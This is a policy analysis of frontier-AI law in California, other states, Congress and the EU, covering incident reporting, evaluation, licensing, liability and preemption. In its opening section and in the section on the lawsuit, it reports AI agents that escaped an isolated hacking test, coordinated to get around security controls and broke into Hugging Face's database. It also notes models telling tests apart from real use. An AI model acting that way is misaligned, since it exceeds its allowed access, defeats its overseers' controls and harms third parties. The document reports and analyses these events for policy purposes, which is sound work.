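In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. City & State PA (2026) reported that OpenAI had isolated the test environment, but the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), said that hundreds of agents had coordinated to get around security controls.

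Whether SB 53 requires a company to report such an event depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. The act recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it up) without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
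4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The Hugging Face break-in was an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control. Legislators clearly had such conduct in mind, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control. But the break-in apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it was not one of the first three kinds of incident. The fourth kind is closer, since the models certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but finding a hole in a test environment is not obviously deception. OpenAI could also have argued that a test of hacking ability is designed to elicit this sort of behaviour.

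Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law therefore did not cover the most prominent AI accident of its first year. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

If the agents had broken into a hospital and cut the power to its ventilators, OpenAI would have had 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. If someone had died as a result, the company would also have had 15 days after discovering this to tell the Office of Emergency Services what had happened, when, why it qualified for reporting, and whether the model was being used internally. The office would have reviewed the report and could have passed it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public would have had no right to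 see the report, though the office must publish a summary of such reports each year, without names.

Even then, SB 53 would not have let any official order OpenAI to stop its tests or switch off the model. The attorney general could have sued only if OpenAI had failed to report, misled the public or broken its own framework.

The newer laws would probably not have done much better. A 72-hour deadline gets information to the state sooner, but only if an incident qualifies. Illinois's definitions closely track those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators wrote all three laws with mass casualties in mind. A near miss can reveal the same failure of control as a disaster while there is still time to fix it, and other industries treat near misses as warnings. U.S. airlines, for example, must report certain dangerous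 events in flight even when nobody is hurt.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It says it notified the affected organisations, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. Other AI companies then disclosed incidents of their own, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The request may have been partly an attempt to repair its reputation, but a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

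### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuit

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-documented complaint of a breach of SB 53 in September 2026. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of "loss of control", but according to the group it had not done so for its new Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the allegation. If the allegation is right, OpenAI may have broken both the duty to follow its own framework and the duty to summarise its assessments when it releases a model. Before 2026, this would only have been a broken promise. The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

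Attorneys general have put more effort into the Hugging Face break-in. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. The coalition included Pennsylvania, which has no frontier law. It argued that the experimental model had operated without adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

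On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a very old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, compensation for people and organisations that lost money, and an order to stop the unfair practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes the main allegations:

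- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models, although it had assured the public that strong ones were in place.
- It ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, that its agents had escaped their test environment.
- It answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

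OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. Bonta has not yet had to prove his allegations in court.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. A deception claim lets a state use a company's promises against it, even those that no AI statute requires. The $2,500 penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but a court can multiply it by finding many violations, and an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more than either sum. But lawsuits are slow. Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years, during which OpenAI will release many more models.

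Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 has made a catastrophe less likely. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual summary of incidents on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). That summary may be short, since even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due from the same date.

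### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 deliberately relies on disclosure. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a study from a group of experts. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out the approach that became known as "trust but verify", though it took no position on any particular bill.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that policymakers who write detailed rules now may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may come to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence in the meantime. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose how well these work. Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

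SB 53 does not give the state the power to inspect laboratories or test models, and it does not require companies to let outsiders do so. Officials depend on what companies send them, what whistleblowers tell them, and what the attorney general can get with a subpoena. The lawsuit suggests that they may miss a lot. According to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

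Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53 needs further work. They want California to develop stronger independent evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may then advance extremely fast. Even basic questions about carrying out the law are still open, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

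Verification also needs people who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one, and the companies want to hire them too. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project and had proposed the system of private regulators, is now at OpenAI.

A more basic objection is that disclosure does not stop a dangerous release. A company can publish a report that describes a serious danger and release the model the same day. SB 53 would forbid this only if the framework the company wrote for itself did. The legislators seem to have known this, because they wrote in the act that they intended to create more transparency, but that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

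AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable when harm is gradual or reversible, because customers, courts and legislators have time to react to what they learn. The argument is much weaker for the catastrophes SB 53 addresses. If a model helps someone release a dangerous germ, even a good transparency report does little to help, and if the company has released the weights for download, it cannot recall them.

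The Hugging Face break-in complicates this objection, because both models did the damage during a test and one of them was still unreleased. A law that only required the state's approval before release would have come too late for the unreleased model. To prevent such accidents, a regulator would need some authority over what companies do with models in their own laboratories.

### California's bills of December 2026

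On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that would give the state such a say. Newsweek describes both.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's **AB 1**, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to large developers so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protection and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. The office could have used that power to halt OpenAI's tests in July once it learned of the break-in.

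**SB 27**, state senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses the speed of development. Developers would have to report each month how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power a company uses for frontier research, require it to devote a minimum share to reducing risks, and delay or limit its internal use of models that automate AI research.

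This last power would address the reason Anthropic and OpenAI gave for weakening their promises, which was that a company cannot slow down alone. A state limit would apply to several of the main competitors at once. It would not apply to laboratories beyond California's reach, as the companies would surely point out. SB 27 would also require judgements that no regulator has much experience making. Regulators can count computing operations fairly easily, but nobody knows what share of them a company should devote to safety.

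Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both bills. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty. Some in the industry also want binding limits. Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities and for government evaluation of advanced models.

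The record of earlier bills is less encouraging for the sponsors. CSIS compared state proposals up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, and that those that became law mostly reflected what companies already did. None of the newer bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan kept the kill switch. AB 1 would go further than a kill switch by letting the state itself order a suspension. But CSIS finished its comparison before the Hugging Face break-in, and Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January 2027. A draft federal bill could still block parts of both proposals by suspending state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

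## National standards for AI developers

A national standard is a requirement on AI developers or users that a national government or the European Union makes legally binding, whatever the document containing it is called.

Some documents look like national standards but fail this test, including NIST's AI guidance and the Joint Commitment of September 2026, even though the president signed the latter. Duball took the Joint Commitment as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

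Guidance can gain legal force when a law refers to it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence in court if they substantially follow NIST's risk framework for generative AI. Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but describes one way to meet compulsory duties. Those duties still apply to Meta, which refused to sign the code.

### How national standards are supposed to work

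Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model in which officials and outside experts write the rules together, national governments enforce them, and like-minded countries harmonise them. The experts contribute knowledge that officials lack, and governments have the power to punish violations.

A fine deters a company only if it is large enough. If a company cares only about money, it will obey a rule when

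*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and proves a violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. With even odds of getting caught, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million deters only violations worth less than $500,000. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Google's parent company took in about $400 billion in 2025, so its fine could reach about $12 billion. Even a one-in-ten chance of paying that would outweigh a gain of up to $1.2 billion.

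Thinking of national standards mainly as rules on deployment, as Emery-Xu and colleagues do, is now too narrow, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Several of the newer laws and bills also cover what a company does with a model before anyone outside can use it.

Governments have four main instruments: disclosure, mandatory evaluation, approval before release, and liability. The first three are listed from least to most restrictive for developers. Liability applies after harm has occurred, and a government can combine it with any of the others.

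### Disclosure

Disclosure rules require AI developers to tell the public or a regulator what they have built and how they manage its dangers. The EU AI Act has applied such rules to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A company that offers a model in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are among the most powerful.

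Some disclosure rules would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, even though it fell below California's reporting threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, has four triggers for reporting, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Loss of control is one of the three, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Legislators could therefore close the gap in California's law by redrafting it, without giving up on disclosure.

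A more serious weakness is that officials learn only what the company has measured and is willing to admit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards set by the federal government rather than by the companies.

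### Mandatory evaluation

An evaluation rule requires someone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act imposes this duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computing. Providers must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

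CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. These harms include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. The AI Act does not require outside evaluators, but the Code of Practice generally does, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can also ask a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine the company if it refuses. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will use them.

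Many of the tests that legislators want do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. It concluded that the most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods nobody has yet developed. Legally requiring a company to test for loss of control therefore does not ensure a meaningful result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may be a poor guide to how a model will behave later.

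Someone must also decide what counts as safe enough. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would judge whether a company had reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That judgment is partly technical, but it also depends on how much danger the public should accept in exchange for better medicine or cheaper software. A private verifier has no obvious authority to decide that, especially when the developer pays for the audit.

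Governments could do the testing themselves, but they would need far more money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, has an appropriation of $15 million, according to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The FAQ describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 that would authorise $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government pay scale. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

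### Approval before release

Approval regulation makes it illegal to sell or release a product until a regulator agrees that it is acceptable. It puts the burden of proof on the company, so a product with uncertain risks stays off the market. A disclosure rule would let the company sell that product as long as it disclosed the uncertainty.

The best-known example of approval regulation comes from medicine. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, was not satisfied with the evidence and kept asking for more. While the company was trying to supply it, doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children were affected worldwide, but very few in the United States. Approval regulation worked because it let Kelsey keep the drug off the market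 without knowing that it was dangerous to unborn children.

China comes closest to approval regulation for AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. Formally this is a filing, but in practice companies wait until the regulator accepts it. Under an official technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules, or have it blocked if it is foreign. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

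By March 2025 the Chinese regulator had registered more than 300 services, and the country's developers have remained among the strongest in the world. This is evidence that a government can check models before release without destroying its industry. It is much weaker evidence that approval prevents catastrophes, because the Chinese tests focus on content, much of it political. The measures also exempt research and development that does not provide a service to the public, so a Chinese company would not need approval for an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

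The same problem affects any scheme that begins at release, because developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months first, and a thief can steal a model before it is released. If Ball is right that developers now change their models almost weekly, a regulator must also either approve every change, which would take an enormous staff, or decide which changes are big enough to matter.

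Requiring approval also gives regulators an incentive to be too cautious. The victims of a bad drug appear in newspapers, while people who would have benefited from a delayed drug seldom know it. Some excess caution seems reasonable for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, but it would be harder to justify for a slightly better coding assistant. Whether approval is worthwhile therefore depends largely on which models need it.

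### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. The company decides how careful to be, so officials do not have to understand the technology in advance. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the company was careless, which is hard when the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability removes this requirement.

The EU is about to make such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show fault. The directive compensates only individuals, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House, might have helped. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make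 developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

A court cannot collect more than a company has. An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt any developer, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers no extra reason to prevent one that would kill ten million. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear power. The United States requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but it also caps what they owe. Liability is better suited to harms on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim and culprit are known and a company can afford to pay for the damage.

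### The federal review of August 2026

No US statute requires frontier developers to submit their models for evaluation or approval. The Trump administration came close to demanding this in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

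The order that Trump signed in early June was milder. It asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, as two members of Congress explained in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse where developers and critical infrastructure operators could find and fix software flaws together, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Separately, CAISI already had agreements to test unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

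The review framework followed in August. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director invited the leading developers to read a draft early that month. The tests focus on whether a model can hack critical software and systems. Part of the framework is classified for good reasons, since a published hacking test would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a model must do to pass, or whether the government treats competitors alike.

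The framework is voluntary, so it is not a national standard. However, the government has shown that it can compel developers by other means. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos or its public version, Fable. A developer that cannot check every user's citizenship has little choice but to withdraw such a model from everyone. The White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE.

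A company that has seen this happen will probably volunteer, so in practice the federal review is somewhere between a voluntary commitment and approval regulation. It has some of the force of a licence, but no statute specifies what a developer must prove, how quickly officials must decide, or where a company can appeal.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Three proposals in Congress would replace this arrangement with law. Hashim and colleagues note that each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

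| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The new regulator, by refusing approval | Secretary of Commerce |
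| When the powers start | July version: 180 days to write the main rules | Once the regulator can issue approvals | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July; revised summary published 19 November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking.

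The July version sorts developers by size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

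The secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored one for 90 days would risk at least $900 million, a far more serious penalty than SB 53's. But the secretary could issue an order only if there were an imminent risk of a catastrophe on the same scale as in SB 53, and the Hugging Face break-in might not have met that test either.

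The bill also gives little detail about the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong analysis, points out that the bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions section. The under secretary would have to license the verifiers, guard against conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for frameworks. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

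**The MONITOR Act** is a form of approval regulation. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called for a law to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration does now. Formalising it would benefit even developers if it gave them known criteria and a way to appeal. But a requirement that applies only at release would not cover internal tests.

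**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. Rep. Sara Jacobs said the bill was meant to ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

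It is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of AI development. CAISI could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the resources companies put into building them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. California's SB 27 has a similar aim, but a federal limit would cover developers in every state. There is no agreed unit for measuring the growth of a model's capabilities, so CAISI would probably have to rely on cruder limits, such as computing power.

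None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump can veto the bills it passes.

### What a national government can do that a state cannot

National governments have secret information about threats. An evaluator must know how nuclear weapons work to tell whether a chatbot's answer about them is dangerous, and in the United States most of that knowledge is classified. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked on tests for such answers with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. California's Office of Emergency Services could not run these tests alone. An intelligence agency may also know that a foreign service is trying to steal a particular company's model,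 and it can judge the company's security against that threat instead of a general checklist.

National governments also control exports and borders. California can sue a company for what it does to Californians, but it has no export control law to keep a model from users in Russia. The June directive imposed a similar restriction within a day, and China can block a foreign chatbot that ignores its rules. These powers are limited because once a company has put a model's weights online, people can copy them across a border in minutes without customs officers noticing.

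Finally, a national government can negotiate with other countries. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for binding agreements with foreign powers. California can share information with EU regulators, but it cannot promise that American companies will slow down if Chinese ones do. Domestic rules can help in such negotiations, since a country that already inspects its own developers has something to offer when it asks another to do the same.

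All three advantages matter most for the dangers that state laws have the most trouble addressing, such as weapons, espionage and foreign developers. They matter less for deceptive advertising or a failure to publish a safety report, which a state attorney general can handle quite well.

### Capture, delay and the concentration of power

Critics of national standards often warn of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that the regulator had not properly understood pushed their noses down. AI developers have an even greater knowledge advantage over their regulators than Boeing had, and they can pay experts much more than regulators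 can.

Companies are already trying to influence the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Other safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

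The usual reply is that weak rules are also a victory for industry, so the risk of capture is a reason to design a regulator well, not to do without one. The SAFE AI Act would have government employees do the tests, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of AI companies. The Anthropic episode suggests that publicity also helps. But it helps most when a bill is new and reporters are paying attention. Regulators write most of their detailed rules later, in proceedings that few people outside the affected companies follow.

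The objection that national standards take too long is harder to answer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. In the United States, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait its biggest problem. Developers release several generations of models in that time.

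Legislators can reduce the delay by putting goals in the statute and letting a regulator update the details. The EU did this when it allowed the Commission to change the computing threshold and designate smaller models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its thresholds but, according to the summary, not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Emergency powers can also reduce the delay because they can take effect immediately, but they suit dangers that are already visible, and most of a safety regulator's work is to prevent dangers from getting that far.

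The third objection is that the government could abuse its power to license models. An official who can block a model because it is dangerous can also block it because the company has offended the president, or approve a rival's model as a favour. More than a billion people use this technology to find information, so licensing it could also give the government power over what they read. China's rules show that this is possible, since its regulator tests chatbots for their political answers.

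Supporters of regulation can point out that power is already concentrated in the hands of a few unelected executives. They can also limit what officials may do, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. The secretary would have to give written reasons and justify an order at an expedited hearing. The company could go to court, Congress would receive every order, and no federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Such a rule might have prevented the June export directive, or at least forced the administration to defend it.

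These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders but do not address what else officials might do with their access. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model for its ability to break into computers learns about that ability before the public does. The National Security Agency, which takes part in the federal work on software flaws, also breaks into foreign computers as part of its job.

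## How state and national rules fit together

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and Congress may soon do the same. It would then have to decide whether to leave the state laws in force. That decision depends largely on whether state and federal rules are complements or substitutes.

Two tools are *complements* when each covers a failure of the other or makes it work better, and *substitutes* when one makes the other unnecessary. Suppose a state regulator and a federal regulator each catch half of all dangerous incidents. If the incidents they miss are unrelated, together they catch three quarters, because each finds half of what the other misses. If they miss the same incidents because they use the same definitions, the second regulator adds paperwork but the two still catch only half.

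American legislators borrow heavily from one another, so their laws could easily end up duplicating each other instead of filling each other's gaps. The three state laws probably share the gap in reporting that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, so for near misses of that kind, three laws are hardly better than one. Illinois's annual audit adds more, since an auditor may find a problem that the company never reported.

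Federal rules could draw on classified information and control over exports, which states lack. State rules can fill the gap when Congress does not act, or when an administration does not want to punish a favoured company. Each can also strengthen the other. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and to sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This would give a federal standard up to 50 more enforcers, and states would not have to write their own standards.

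### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law overrides a state law that clashes with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes three forms:

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces, and courts decide how far the wording reaches.
- **Conflict preemption.** Nobody can obey both laws at once, or the state law gets in the way of what the federal government was trying to do. This can defeat a state law that no express clause covers. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against an injured driver who faulted Honda for selling a car without an airbag. The preemption clause in the federal car safety law did not cover the driver's lawsuit, but federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.
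- **Field preemption.** Federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room. Nuclear safety is one such field. In 1983 the Supreme Court still let California block new reactors, but only because the state's reasons were economic.

The Honda case could matter for AI. If Congress deliberately let developers choose their own safeguards, a court might find that a state law requiring a particular safeguard conflicted with that policy, even if the federal law did not mention the states.

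Congress can also decide how much room to leave states by setting either a *floor*, which state rules may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and most states require employers to pay more than its $7.25 an hour. Federal meat inspection law sets a ceiling on requirements for slaughterhouses, so states may not add their own. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on that ceiling to stop California from applying its own rules on pigs too weak to walk, including a ban on selling their meat. In 2023 the Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens. No federal statute displaced state rules on how farmers house pigs, just as none now displaces state rules on frontier AI.

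### Equivalence clauses

California, New York and Illinois planned for a future federal standard by including equivalence clauses in their laws. These clauses let a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal standard that is about as strict or stricter. Morrison Foerster explains that state officials decide which federal standards qualify. The California and New York clauses cover only incident reports, while Illinois's also covers safety frameworks and audits. Illinois's agency must designate any federal standard that qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services "may" do so.

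To see how this would work in California, suppose Congress required developers to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of losing control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt.

1. The Office of Emergency Services compares the federal rule with California's, decides that it is at least substantially equivalent, and adopts a regulation designating it.
2. A developer that would rather prepare one report than several declares to the office that it will follow the federal rule.
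3. On a Monday morning the developer discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a test and broken into another company's server. It reports this to the Commerce Department on Wednesday, and California treats it as having complied with state law too.
4. If the developer waits until Friday, it breaks the federal rule. Under the equivalence clause it has then also violated California's act, so the state's attorney general could presumably seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

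California's own definition would probably not have required the developer to report this break-in. If the developer chose to follow the federal rule instead, the state could punish it for concealing the near miss. A cautious company might therefore prefer to file separate state and federal reports.

The office's comparison could also be difficult. A flat 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's usual 15 days but more lenient than the 24 hours California allows when there is an imminent danger to life. The statute does not specify how to weigh these differences against each other.

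California also accepts a federal rule even if it doesn't require developers to send the state a copy of the report. New York requires developers who use its clause to send copies to the state office, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York would therefore know about an incident even if the Commerce Department ignored the report.

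Morrison Foerster point out that these clauses make conflict preemption less likely, because a developer that can satisfy both governments by following the federal rule will struggle to show that state and federal law conflict. The clauses do not protect the state laws if Congress expressly displaces them. Developers have had little chance to use the clauses because Congress has not yet passed a comparable standard.

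A different Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have made state law a temporary substitute for federal law. According to the summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the act would stop applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements". The summary includes no condition that the federal requirements be as strict, so a weak federal rule could have ended a stronger state one.

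### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to halt state AI regulation without putting much in its place. Their budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models and systems. A later compromise cut the ban to five years. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

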